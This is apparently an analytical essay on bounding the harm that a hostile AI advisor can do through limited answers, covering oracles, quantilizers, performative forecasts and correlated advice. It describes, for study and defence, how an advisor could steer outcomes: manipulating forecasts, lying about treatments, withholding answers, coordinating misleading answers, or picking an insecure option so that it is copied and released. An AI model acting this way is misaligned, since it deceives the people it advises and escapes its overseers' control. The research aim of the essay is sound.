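The judge limited the prosecutor's influence by knowing the prosecutor's rule and reasoning correctly. Two cruder limits don't depend on either. They hold however intelligent or hostile the advisor is, even if the decision-maker is gullible, frightened or wrong about what the answers mean. They assume only that the advisor has no way to affect the world except choosing one of k answers that somebody else has fixed.

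### The worst action on the list

If the official who reviews building projects commits to approving on "yes" and rejecting on "no", the outcome can't be worse than that of the worse action. The same is true for k answers if she decides beforehand what to do after each one.

She has to judge each action by its worst case, though, because the advisor answers after learning the state. A hostile system could answer "yes" for every unsound project and "no" for every sound one. She would then get all 100 wrong, which is 80 fewer correct decisions than she would make with no advice. That risk may be acceptable if little is at stake, as with garden sheds.

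An action can also look harmless because it is harmless on most days. For the manager of the building with the possible gas leak, staying inside is safe on 999 days in 1,000. A comment on *Contest* gives a higher-stakes example. If a dangerous AI were about to emerge and one of the listed actions would stop it, an oracle that expected a reward from that AI would recommend a different action.

The limit is most useful when the decision-maker would accept any item on the list. A city that asks which of ten streets to repave first risks, at worst, starting with the wrong street. But if the city hasn't decided how it will respond to the answer, it can't work out the worst case. An engineer who hears "Elm Street" might repave it, or conclude that the street is about to collapse and close it.

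### At most k times the risk of a random choice

Some lists are too long for anyone to check every item. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 recipes for a new battery and asks an advisor to name one. The staff believe that a recipe picked at random has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a serious accident. How much could a hostile advisor raise that risk?

For each recipe, consider the event that naming it would lead to an accident, given everything the staff would do on hearing the name. A hostile advisor can cause an accident only if at least one of these k events holds. The chance of that is at most the sum of their separate chances. A random choice names each recipe with probability 1/k, so its risk is that same sum divided by k. Therefore

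P(harm from a hostile choice) ≤ k × P(harm from a random choice).

With 1,000 recipes, the hostile advisor can cause an accident with probability at most 1,000/100,000, or 1 in 100.

The advisor reaches this limit if at most one recipe can be dangerous at a time. The list then has a 1% chance of containing a dangerous recipe, and the advisor names that recipe whenever there is one. If the danger instead comes from an ingredient that all 1,000 recipes share, the advisor's choice makes no difference and the risk stays at 1 in 100,000. The same derivation works for expected costs, as long as no cost is negative.

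In the formula, the staff have to believe that the random choice came from the advisor. If they take fewer precautions with a recipe because a trusted AI named it, the 1 in 100,000 figure has to include the added risk. The laboratory could measure this effect by secretly replacing some of the advisor's answers with random ones.

The k-fold limit is no help to the judge. If she convicts whenever she hears "guilty", choosing the answer by coin flip would lead her to convict half of all defendants. The limit is twice that, which is every defendant. Convictions stayed at 60% because she knew the prosecutor's rule. The k-fold limit helps only when a random choice causes harm in much less than 1/k of cases.

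Statisticians use the same argument to limit errors when they reuse data. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) consider an analyst who sees one result before running a second analysis on the same data. Suppose that, for any fixed first result, the second analysis would go wrong with probability at most β. If the first result could take k values, the chance of going wrong is at most kβ, even though the first result came from the same data. The proof makes no assumption about how the data arose.

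A related result from computer security, the "miracle" theorem, limits how much the recipient of an answer can gain. As recounted in Mestel (2019), *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems*, it implies that someone who sees one of k possible answers can expect at most k times the payoff available without it, for any goal with payoffs between 0 and 1. Restricting an advisor to k answers therefore limits the benefit of its advice, as well as the harm, to a factor of k.

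Both limits depend on the number of possible answers, not on the average information that channel capacity measures. Mestel cites an example from the computer scientist Geoffrey Smith in which an attacker learns a system's entire secret one time in eight. The system still looks fairly secure because, on average, seven-eighths of the uncertainty remains.

The gap can be much larger. Suppose an advisor stays silent 39 times in 40 and otherwise sends one of about a million messages, conveying less than one bit on average. If exactly one of those messages would cause a disaster, and only the advisor knows which, the advisor can still cause the disaster one time in 40. An advisor with only two possible answers, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being disastrous, could cause a disaster at most two times in a million.

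### Quantilizers

The same factor appears in a proposal for limiting an AI's choices from the inside. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the example of an AI that must win money on the stock market and has no regard for whether it causes a crash. In 2016, Jessica Taylor, a researcher there, proposed making such a system a *quantilizer*. It starts from a distribution of actions that people trust, such as those of human traders, ranks the actions by the stated goal, and picks at random from the top fraction q instead of looking for the best possible action.

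*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) sets out Taylor's proof that a quantilizer takes no action more than 1/q times as often as the trusted distribution does. Its expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times that of imitating the distribution. A hostile advisor choosing among k random draws from the distribution faces the same limit with k in place of 1/q, because it can choose an action only if one of the draws produced it. The quantilizer must be trusted to rank the actions honestly and then choose at random, whereas the limit for k draws holds without any trust in the advisor's internal workings.

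Carey shows that the quantilizer's guarantee also requires a cap on hidden benefits. Without one, a trusted distribution can look safe on average because large benefits cancel large harms, and the quantilizer may keep the harms and lose the benefits. The k-fold limit fails in the same way when applied to net harm. Suppose half the items on a list do 100 units of good and half do 100 units of harm. A random choice does zero net harm on average, so the k-fold limit is also zero, but a hostile choice does 100 units of harm.

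In three simulated tasks where the stated score differed from the true one, Carey found that quantilizers got better true scores than systems that maximized the stated score. A quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation of human players in only one task, controlling a hopping robot. The theoretical guarantee applies only to a different task, a pinball game, where quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

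### The low-bandwidth oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke apply the worst-action limit to the risk of escape, since their low-bandwidth oracle can pick only from answers its users have judged safe. Users who want general messages rather than items from a menu estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones.

The list isn't enough if the oracle plans ahead, since it could give a series of answers that are each safe but together lead to its release. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore confine its reward to a single *episode*, meaning one answer and what follows from it by a set time. For example, users choosing a research project could fund the oracle's choice and another project picked at random. They would then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out, and end the episode.

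Two oracles can create the same problem. Suppose the users are confident that any 5-bit message is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers. They could ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. Each oracle chooses from 32 messages, but together they choose from 1,024, and nobody has established that those are safe. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider the arrangement safe if the users can verify the first half and reward the first oracle before they run the second. If the users can judge only the complete answer, each oracle could supply half of a dangerous message.

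### Twenty yes-or-no answers

The k-fold limit weakens just as quickly, because the numbers of possible answers multiply. If the laboratory uses a series of yes-or-no answers to pick from a longer list of recipes, with the same 1 in 100,000 risk from a random pick, the limit becomes:

| Yes-or-no answers | Recipes they can select among | Chance of harm, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.002% |
| 5 | 32 | 0.03% |
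| 10 | 1,024 | 1% |
| 15 | 32,768 | 33% |
| 17 | 131,072 | no limit |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | no limit |

From the seventeenth answer on, the formula gives a limit above 100%, so it rules nothing out. This may reflect a real danger as well as a failure of the proof. If one recipe in 100,000 is dangerous and the dangerous ones are scattered at random, a list of 1,048,576 recipes contains about ten of them, and twenty answers are enough to identify any recipe on the list.

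The risk grows much more slowly if each answer settles a separate matter and no harm depends on a combination of answers. If a random answer to each question has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing harm, a hostile advisor answering twenty such questions can cause harm with probability at most 20 × 2/100,000, or 1 in 2,500. However, it is hard to know whether the matters really are separate.

Users can also limit the number of combinations by deciding when to stop asking. Mestel proves that, for a system without randomness, the right measure is the number of different outputs an observer could see while following a given strategy. Someone who asks up to twenty questions but stops at the first "no" can see only 21 different sequences of answers. Stopping at the second "no" allows 211. Dwork and colleagues use a similar idea to let analysts check many hypotheses against the same data. As long as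 nearly all the checks give the expected result, a short description covers the whole record, so the record reveals little about the data.

### What counts as an answer

To apply the limit, one has to count everything the advisor can vary and the decision-maker can notice. A probability given to three decimals, from 0.000 to 1.000, allows 1,001 answers, and the option to refuse makes 1,002. If the decision-maker can also tell in which of sixty seconds an answer arrived, there are 60,061. With the laboratory's base rate, the timing alone would raise the limit from about 1% to 60%. An earlier post by Simon Fischer, *pivotal acts using an unaligned agi*, suggests holding every answer until a fixed time and treating a late one as a refusal.

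An advisor may have little choice even when the answer is long. Suppose the users want a proof of a theorem and will accept only the shortest one, or the alphabetically first if several are equally short. The proof may fill a thousand pages, but the advisor can only supply it or withhold it. Fischer explains how a simple program could, in principle, verify such an answer by exchanging messages with the advisor. The users could also obtain the proof through yes-or-no questions, by asking whether a proof exists that begins with a given string of symbols and verifying each reply. The advisor would then send thousands of bits without choosing any of them.

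The advisor could still choose when to refuse. Withholding some answers might lead its users to ask other questions, which could guide them toward a plan of the advisor's own. Fischer considers this a potentially fatal problem. The post suggests replacing systems that seem to be holding back, or committing in advance to which question will follow each response.

### A dispute over one bit

Fischer's *How to safely use an optimizer* (2024) describes a way to restrict an advisor's answers without shortening them. The users have an automatic test for acceptable designs, but fear that a few of the designs that pass are traps. They use a random rule to assign every possible design to one of m groups, and accept only designs from the first group. That group probably contains no traps if there are far fewer traps than groups, and probably contains at least one acceptable design if there are more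 acceptable designs than groups.

Suppose a trillion designs pass the test, 1,000 of them are traps, and there are a billion groups. The chance that a trap ends up in the first group is at most 1,000 in a billion, or one in a million. That group would hold about 1,000 passing designs for the advisor to choose from. The k-fold limit gives the same figure, because one passing design in a billion is a trap and the advisor has about 1,000 options. If the advisor offers no design, the users may be tempted to use fewer groups, but Fischer warns that the advisor might be withholding an answer until they do.

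A commenter called gwern objected that dangerous plans are common. In gwern's scenario, a laboratory asks for a plan to cure cancer, and the plan needs a database. Two popular products would work equally well, but one comes with a default password that people forget to change. If the laboratory picks that one, strangers get in through the database, copy the AI and release it online. An AI that could secretly control only this choice would pick the insecure product every time, so a single bit would be enough to free it.

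Another commenter replied that choosing between two complete plans is different from choosing which detail to control. Fischer agreed and said that measuring optimization in bits is subtler than it looks.

Suppose half of all workable plans use the insecure database, and every one of those leads to a leak. An advisor choosing between two plans drawn at random can cause a leak 75% of the time, because that is how often at least one of them is insecure. If the laboratory instead asks the advisor which database to use, it can cause a leak every time. Neither figure exceeds twice the 50% risk of a random choice, so gwern's scenario is consistent with the k-fold limit. One bit does so much damage in that scenario because a random choice is already so risky.

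Suppose only one plan in a million contains a fatal detail. An advisor choosing between two random plans can cause a disaster at most twice in a million times. But if someone asks it to decide that detail, a random answer is fatal half the time, and a hostile advisor will always give the fatal answer. The base rate of fatal answers depends on the question, so whoever writes the question strongly affects how much harm one bit can do.

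Fischer also replied that the laboratory could keep the AI's computer off the internet, and that ordinary security failures are easier to prevent than the plans of a superintelligent adversary. Gwern answered that people had already connected language models to the internet.

### Whether anyone can know the base rate

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilization to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten one. It then raises the questions of where a trusted distribution comes from and how anyone would estimate its expected error. The same questions apply to a list of answers. The laboratory would need about 300,000 random trials without an accident to be 95% confident that a random recipe causes one less than once in 100,000 times. If it could run that many trials, it could test all 1,000 recipes instead.

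A rough estimate may be enough if harm is extremely rare. Fischer argues that plans to take over the world are so hard to devise that there must be many orders of magnitude fewer of them than acceptable answers. This argument is more convincing for elaborate plots than for ordinary oversights like the default password, which require no planning. Filling the list with things people have already used safely for years also makes a low base rate easier to defend, but it leaves out most new ideas.

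Making a list short enough to be safe can also make it useless. *Contest* acknowledges that users of a low-bandwidth oracle can't ask whatever they like or clear up misunderstandings in a long discussion. The usefulness of a short list depends on how common good answers are. Suppose a random recipe has a 0.5% chance of making a better battery. A list of 1,000 random recipes then has a 99.3% chance of containing at least one good recipe. An honest advisor could find it, while a hostile one could cause an accident at most 1% of the time.

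If only one recipe in ten million works, the list contains a working recipe at most one time in 10,000, and even a perfect advisor is almost no help. The laboratory could lengthen the list, but the limit on harm would rise in proportion. A list of 100,000 recipes would still contain a working one at most 1% of the time, and at that length the k-fold limit would no longer rule out an accident.

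## Whether an advisor scored on accuracy has reason to steer

A hostile advisor can still do some harm despite the limits on it, and whether a real advisor would do so depends partly on what it gains from each answer. The contractor earned a fee for every approval, and the prosecutor wanted convictions. An advisor could instead be scored only on accuracy. This works when the answer doesn't affect the outcome, but when it does, the advisor can sometimes score higher by making the outcome easier to predict.

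### Paying for accurate probabilities

Suppose a forecaster reports a probability p of rain tomorrow. A *scoring rule* sets the payment for each combination of report and weather. The quadratic score, for example, pays 1 − 2(1 − p)² if it rains and 1 − 2p² if it stays dry. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 30% expects 0.58 from reporting 30%, 0.50 from reporting 50% and 0.40 from reporting 0%. A rule is *strictly proper* if reporting the probability one believes always has a higher expected score than any other report, as it does under the quadratic score.

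Some algebra shows why. The expected score equals

q² + (1 − q)² − 2(p − q)².

The part before the minus sign measures how predictable the weather is. It is 1 if the forecaster is certain and 0.5 if rain and dry weather are equally likely. The rest is a penalty for reporting anything other than q. A forecast can't change tomorrow's weather, so all the forecaster can do is avoid the penalty.

A *performative prediction* changes the probability of what it predicts, so the event's probability q depends on the forecast p. The forecaster can then raise the score by pushing q toward 0 or 1, even if doing so incurs a small penalty.

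### A forecast that can start a bank run

In an example from Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, a newspaper's AI publishes the chance that a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the AI reports p, the actual chance of a run becomes

p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

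The second term is zero at 10%, 60% and 90%. These three reports are *self-confirming*, which means that each is exactly right once people have read it. The quadratic score treats them very differently:

| AI's report | Actual chance of a run | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.838 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.820 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.520 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.820 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.892 |

Reports of 10% and 90% get the same score because a likely run is as predictable as an unlikely one. The 60% report is just as accurate, but it scores much worse because the outcome is harder to predict. A report of 100% scores best, even though it isn't self-confirming. It is off by 5.4 percentage points, but the penalty is only about 0.006, and the outcome is much more predictable. By reporting 100% instead of 10%, the AI gains 0.07 points and exposes the bank's customers to more than nine times the risk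 of a run.

Whether an AI would respond to this incentive depends on how its developers trained it. If they train it only on past events, which its forecasts couldn't have affected, the training doesn't directly reward influence. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists several ways the problem could arise anyway. The AI might search for the report with the highest expected score, or selection might favor influence without anyone intending it. For example, a newspaper that tried several versions of its AI and kept the one with the best live score would tend to keep one that reports 100%.

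Some training methods remove the reward for influence. Oesterheld and colleagues consider a procedure that repeatedly adjusts the forecast to match the outcomes that followed the previous one, while treating those outcomes as fixed. If the newspaper's AI starts by forecasting a 50% chance of a bank run, the actual chance is 47.6%. It reports that figure next, and its forecasts eventually settle at 10%. If it starts at 70%, it moves to 71.8% and eventually settles at 90%. The AI is no longer rewarded for steering toward either result, but a poor starting forecast can still lead to a likely bank run.

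### How far the best report can be from the truth

Oesterheld and colleagues also prove a limit on the error in the best report. For an event that either happens or doesn't, it says

error ≤ sensitivity × slope / curvature.

The sensitivity is how many percentage points the actual chance moves when the report moves by one. The slope and curvature are those of an honest forecaster's expected score, graphed against probability. A steep slope means the forecaster gains a lot by changing the probability, and a high curvature means misreporting lowers the expected score sharply. For the quadratic score, slope divided by curvature is the distance between the report and 50%.

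Suppose the self-confirming forecast for a product launch's success is 80%, and each extra point in the forecast adds 0.2 points to the actual chance. The best report under the quadratic score is 90%, which makes the actual chance 82%. The 8-point error equals the limit, 0.2 × 40. In the bank example, the sensitivity at a report of 100% is about 0.27, so the limit is about 13 points, and the actual error is 5.4 points.

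Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of randomly drawn relationships between forecasts and outcomes, the best report is almost never exactly self-confirming unless it lies at an extreme. In their simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10 percentage points were common.

For events with two possible outcomes, a different scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small if the sensitivity has a known upper limit. The proof uses an exponential curve whose slope at p is e^(Kp). Its curvature is K times its slope, so the error is at most the sensitivity divided by K. With a sensitivity of 0.5 and K = 50, the error is at most one percentage point.

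The drawback is that the penalties for misreporting become extremely uneven. With K = 50, the penalty for a small misreport is about 4,000 times as large when the true chance is 67% as when it is 50%. An AI trained on such a score might learn very little about chances near 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues show that every rule with a comparable guarantee has this problem, and that the unevenness grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

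With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee an arbitrarily small error if all one knows is a limit on the sensitivity. For small sensitivities, the error that remains possible is at least proportional to the sensitivity. Splitting the question into several yes-or-no questions doesn't obviously help, because an advisor rewarded for its total score on them is in effect still forecasting all the outcomes together.

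### What this means for yes-or-no answers

The encouraging result for two outcomes assumes that the advisor can report a precise probability, which an advisor limited to "yes" and "no" can't do. Suppose the newspaper's readers react to "yes" as they would to a report of 100%, and to "no" as they would to a report of 0%. "Yes" is then correct 94.6% of the time and "no" 91.9%. An AI rewarded for correct answers would therefore say "yes", and the chance of a run would be 94.6% instead of the 8.1% it would be after "no".

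The newspaper could pay 10% more for a correct "no" than for a correct "yes", which would make "no" the better answer. But to choose that bonus, the newspaper would need to know which outcome it prefers and roughly how readers react. The bonus would also affect questions where the answer doesn't influence the outcome, since the AI would say "yes" only above a 52% chance instead of 50%.

A precise, self-confirming forecast may still be a bad one. A 90% forecast of a bank run would be accurate, and a depositor who relied on it would be sensible to withdraw her money, but the bank's customers would be much safer if the newspaper had published 10%. The exponential rule above gives a higher score to an accurate forecast of a likely run than to an accurate forecast of an unlikely one, so it favors the self-confirming forecast near 90%. Reversing the curve would favor the one near 10%. No strictly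 proper rule makes 60% the highest-scoring of the three, because a self-confirming forecast between two others always scores worse than at least one of them.

### Punishing misreports

The newspaper could also audit its forecaster. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) models audits that are more likely to catch a misreport the further it is from the probability that would hold without the forecaster's influence. If that probability is 80% in the product launch example, the forecaster's best report under the quadratic score is 90% without audits. If scores run from −1 to 0 and the average audit penalty equals the square of the report's distance from 80%, the best report falls to about 84%. With ten times that penalty, it falls to 80.6%.

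No penalty of this kind brings it to exactly 80%, because a tiny exaggeration carries almost no risk in an audit but still makes success slightly more predictable. Chan proves that every strictly proper rule fails in this way unless the honest probability is 0%, 50% or 100%.

A flat fee with audits works in this model. The forecaster's pay then doesn't depend on the outcome, so the only way to earn more is to avoid the penalty by reporting 80%. But as Chan acknowledges, the audit assumes some knowledge of the true probability, and an inaccurate forecast may look as plausible as an accurate one. It's also unclear how to impose such a penalty on an AI system.

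### Forecasts for each possible decision

Some questions have no self-confirming answer. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified example in which officials impose social distancing if the forecast chance of many Covid-19 cases is above 50%. With distancing there are always few cases, and without it there are always many. A high forecast therefore leads to few cases and a low one to many, so neither is accurate. Officials can avoid this by asking for a separate forecast for each policy, because "few cases with distancing, many without" is correct whatever they decide.

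However, conditional forecasts give the advisor a new way to steer. Suppose a clinic must choose between treatment A, which cures 50% of patients, and treatment B, which cures 25%. It asks an advisor for both cure rates and uses the treatment with the higher reported rate. If the advisor is honest, the clinic chooses A, and the advisor's expected quadratic score is 0.5. If the advisor instead reports 20% for A and 25% for B, the clinic chooses B, whose results are more predictable, and the advisor's expected score rises to 0.625. The clinic never tries A, so it doesn't discover the lie, and it cures on average 25 fewer patients out of every 100.

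Hudson traces this example to Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm. In 2010 they proved that if the decision-maker always takes the option that looks best, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent such manipulation by a single advisor. The clinic could pay for cures instead of accuracy, but many decision-makers can't specify what they want that exactly.

Boeken and colleagues propose another remedy for cases where the same forecast applies to several people or events. The clinic can estimate the actual cure rate from its patients and penalize the advisor only for the difference between that rate and the forecast. More predictable results then don't improve the advisor's score. The advisor no longer gains by lying about treatment A, although it isn't penalized for lying either if the clinic never uses A.

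### Making advisors compete

Hudson's remedy is to use at least two advisors and reward each one with its own score minus the average score of the others. A more predictable outcome raises everyone's score equally, so an advisor can't gain from it. For each treatment, the clinic believes the most favorable forecast.

Suppose both advisors claim that A cures 20%. The clinic chooses B, and each advisor gets zero. If one of them switches to the honest figure of 50%, the clinic chooses A, and the honest advisor gets 0.18 while the other loses the same amount. If both instead exaggerate and claim that B cures 90%, one can switch to the true figure of 25%. The clinic still follows the other's claim, and the honest advisor gets about 0.85. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the clinic takes the best option and receives an accurate prediction for it. Among rules that treat outcomes alike, only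 competition of this kind achieves this.

The proof depends on all the advisors knowing the same things. Suppose two advisors both know that treatment A cures 50% of patients. Treatment B cures 45%, but one advisor believes it cures only 10%. The better-informed advisor can report 51% for B so that the clinic chooses it. This forecast is off by 6 points while the rival's is off by 35, so the better-informed advisor gains about 0.24. If it had told the truth, the clinic would have chosen A and both advisors would have scored zero. By choosing B, the clinic loses 5 cures per 100 patients.

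Hudson also tested the idea in a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. Models trained on an ordinary score, with a reward for influencing the decision, became more accurate at first, but then their forecasts across all the actions got worse. Competitive training avoided this and led to better decisions. It still worked in a version that randomly switched off parts of the same model to give the two competitors slightly different forecasts. This is encouraging, but that version didn't include a competitor with a large, lasting advantage in knowledge.

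### Rewarding the advisor only when nobody reads its answer

Armstrong and O'Rourke propose a more direct way to remove the incentive to steer, the *counterfactual oracle*. When users ask a question, a random device occasionally triggers an *erasure*, in which nobody sees the answer and an automatic system scores it once the outcome is known. Otherwise, the system gives the oracle a reward of zero and shuts it down, and then people read the answer.

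The proof is short. Let E be an erasure, F the quantity in question and o the oracle's answer. The expected reward is

P(E) × (expected score of o, given E).

If the erasure E happens, nobody reads the oracle's answer o, so o can't affect F, the quantity it predicts. This restores the condition that proper scoring rules need, and the oracle does best to report the expected value of F given E. It gains nothing from a manipulative answer, because it gets no reward when someone reads its answer. The argument holds however rare erasures are, as long as they sometimes happen and the oracle can't tamper with the automatic scoring.

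The oracle therefore predicts what would happen if nobody read its prediction. Suppose the chance of a bank run is 5% if the newspaper publishes nothing. The oracle reports 5%, and under the earlier formula, publishing that figure raises the actual chance to 8.5%. The forecast is slightly wrong, but the oracle has no reason to prefer a run.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody read the predictions, the companies' profits ranged from 25 down to 0 in steps of 1. If people read them, each company's profit was 70% of its unread figure plus 60% of the prediction. For example, a company that would otherwise earn 6 earned 7.8 after a published prediction of 6, and only a prediction of 10.5 would have been self-confirming. The network learned only from erasures. Its error on unread predictions fell to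 zero, but its published predictions remained too low. When a network that has learned the unread profits perfectly publishes its predictions, actual profits are 30% higher than predicted.

The design has other drawbacks. When an erasure happens, the users must do without the answer and still produce the outcome used to score the oracle. If they ask whether a medical treatment works, they must test the treatment without having seen the oracle's answer. The design is also unsuitable for questions that they can't specify and check automatically.

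It is tempting to ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure, but this undermines the design. If people read the second oracle's answer, the first oracle's reward depends on a world which that answer has influenced. Suppose the second oracle says 5%. The first should then predict 8.5%, the chance of a run after people read "5%". If the oracles are copies that choose their answers in the same way, this reasoning leads back toward the self-confirming forecasts, including 90%. The users therefore have to accept the loss of an erased answer. (The low-bandwidth oracle has no such protection, since people always read what it says.)

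### Training a predictor to be indifferent to its effects

More recent work tries to produce an AI that never develops a preference about what its answers cause. The main example is *Scientist AI*, a design for an AI that explains and predicts without pursuing goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes training it with an objective that doesn't depend on interactions with the real world, and possibly restricting it to counterfactual questions.

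Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) develop the theory further in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Their predictor learns from a fixed set of records, and its target is the probability that a rational reasoner would reach from those records. Developers must not reward it for what happens after its release, as they do with chatbots when they train them on users' approval. They also must not choose between versions by comparing their accuracy in live use, but they may add later events to the records for a future training run.

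The predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers. To choose a forecast to publish about the bank, separate software queries the predictor for the chance of a run if the newspaper published 10%, then 20%, and so on. It looks for figures that match the predictor's answer, finds 10%, 60% and 90%, and chooses among them by a criterion that people can inspect. A sensible criterion would choose 10%. Whoever writes the criterion, rather than the score, now determines which forecast will come true.

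If no forecast is self-confirming, the software can choose the one that comes closest to being so. In the simplified Covid-19 example, this would be 50%, which is still wrong by 50 percentage points. The officials would do better to ask for a separate forecast for each policy.

Scoring a predictor on accuracy alone can leave it free to steer. Bengio and colleagues describe a number that goes up or down by one at each step. If the predictor publishes any chance between 25% and 75% that the number will go up, that becomes the actual chance. Every such forecast is correct, so the predictor could choose forecasts that guide the number toward 5. To exclude this, they propose a symmetry condition that requires the predictor to treat two futures alike if they are mirror images and equally likely beforehand. A predictor that pulled the number up toward 5 would also have to pull it down toward −5,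 so it couldn't guide the number to 5 from both sides. It could still keep the number near zero, because zero is its own mirror image.

They require the training process to respect this symmetry, but not every predictor it produces along the way, and they acknowledge that this is hard to test from behavior. Their main theorem bounds the chance of getting a dangerous predictor by the product of two numbers: the largest share of dangerous predictors among those with similar training scores, and the factor by which training can increase that share. They argue that both numbers are small but haven't measured either in a working system. Their method for preparing the training records is so far only a list of requirements.

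*AI Safety* (2026) places such a predictor inside a larger system of checks. For example, if an AI agent proposes a software patch, the predictor estimates the likely consequences, and the system blocks the patch if the risks exceed preset limits. The theorem seems better suited to this use than to a single high-stakes answer. Bengio and colleagues argue that dangerous predictors are rare because serious harm would require many coordinated errors or very large ones. But one modest error could be enough to cause serious harm if the official would sign the billion-dollar contract on hearing "yes".

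## What repeated questions add up to

A series of answers may mislead a decision-maker even if she could safely act on any one of them. One reason is that each question multiplies the number of possible combinations of answers. Even a few yes-or-no answers can mislead her if she counts the same evidence more than once, and over time she may stop checking the answers.

### Ten copies of one report

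Suppose the official thinks a project is as likely to be sound as not. A test that is right 60% of the time reports that the project is sound, so she should now be 60% sure. If the contractor sends her ten copies of this report under different letterheads, she should still be 60% sure, because the copies contain nothing new. But if she mistakes them for the results of ten independent tests, she multiplies her odds by 1.5 ten times and ends up about 98% sure, at odds of about 58 to 1.

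Treating several answers as independent evidence when they share a source is called *correlation neglect*. Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin (2022), in *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect*, work out how far an advisor can exploit this mistake. In their model, the advisor commits to a rule for a whole set of answers. The listener knows how reliable each answer is on its own, and her only mistake is to assume that the answers are independent in any given state.

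The formula for the simplest case applies to the prosecutor and the judge. With one report, the prosecutor could flag 3/7 of innocent defendants. If he sends m copies of each report, he can flag (3/7)^(1/m) of them.

| Copies of each report | Innocent defendants flagged | Convictions | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 60% | 70% |
| 2 | 65% | 76% | 54% |
| 5 | 84% | 89% | 41% |
| 10 | 92% | 94% | 36% |
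| 100 | 99% | 99% | 31% |

With ten copies, a "guilty" report is only 1.09 times as common for guilty defendants as for innocent ones, and the judge knows this. But she multiplies ten factors of 1.09 together and gets 7/3, just enough to raise the odds she assigns to guilt from 3:7 to 1:1. The p/T ceiling no longer protects her, even though she applies Bayes' rule correctly to each report.

### Making someone believe the opposite of the truth

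Copies push the judge toward the same belief whether or not the defendant is guilty. Levy and colleagues prove the stronger result that, with enough answers, an advisor can, with probability close to 1, give a listener with correlation neglect almost any belief it chooses in each state.

In their main example, the advisor wants the listener to be wrong. Suppose it wants the official to be at least two-thirds sure that sound projects are unsound, and the reverse. With one answer, it can succeed at most a third of the time. Copies of one answer can't get it to half, because "sound" has to be more common for sound projects than for unsound ones. With ten answers that are each 60% accurate, it can succeed two-thirds of the time by coordinating them as follows:

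| | One time in three | Two times in three |
|---|---|---|
| Sound project | 10 "sound" | 4 "sound", 6 "unsound" |
| Unsound project | 10 "unsound" | 6 "sound", 4 "unsound" |

For a sound project, the average share of correct answers is 1/3 × 100% + 2/3 × 40% = 60%, as the official expects. But when she hears four "sound" and six "unsound" answers, she concludes that the project has only a 31% chance of being sound. If she knew how the advisor coordinated the answers, she would never be wrong, because under this scheme four "sound" answers occur only for sound projects.

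The advisor can mislead her even more effectively with many weak answers. If it gives 10,000 answers that are each 51% accurate, it can make her 99% sure of the wrong conclusion 97% of the time. For a sound project, it usually gives 4,942 "sound" answers and 5,058 "unsound" ones. If she believes the answers are independent, that difference of 116 is enough to make her 99% sure the project is unsound.

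Limiting each answer to one bit therefore doesn't help her, and neither does testing the accuracy of each answer separately. She would have to compare the answers with each other. Ten independent tests, each 60% accurate, would all agree less than 1% of the time, whereas these ten all agree a third of the time.

Levy and colleagues call this a worst case because the listener suspects no connection between the answers. People who consult several AI systems probably suspect some connection, but they may underestimate how much it weakens a unanimous verdict. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates panels of advisers that are each right 70% of the time. If 14 advisers were independent, they would all be wrong about once in 20 million cases. With a correlation of 0.2 in the underlying model, they are all wrong once in 2,000 cases, and with a correlation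 of 0.5, about once in 67. The correlations are assumed, so the simulation shows how sensitive unanimity is to shared errors, not how often real systems share them.

### Advice that repeats what she already knows

A single answer can also lead the decision-maker to count her own evidence twice. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, describe a disease that affects one patient in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of patients who have it and 1% of those who don't. After one flag, the chance of disease is 6.5%. After two independent flags, it is 83%. But if the AI's flag only reflects the scan the doctor has already read, it adds nothing, and a doctor who overlooks this will be 83% sure of the disease when she should be 6.5% sure.

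Their model measures *overlap*, the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. If the overlap is above one half and she treats the AI's estimate as independent, a weak AI makes her decisions worse. Suppose a valuer has eight equally informative facts about a house, and her general knowledge of local prices is worth another eight. An AI's estimate draws on four facts, three of which she already has. Treating that estimate as independent raises her expected squared error by 4%, while allowing for the overlap would reduce it by 2%. At this level of overlap, the AI would need more than eight facts to help a valuer who treats its estimate as independent.

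Distrust can offset the double-counting. In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) extended the model to yes-or-no decisions and to people who discount what an AI tells them. They fitted it to data on 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b, two older language models. The participants gave the AI's information a little over a quarter of the weight a rational person would. At that weight, the overlap would have to exceed about 86% before a weak AI did any harm.

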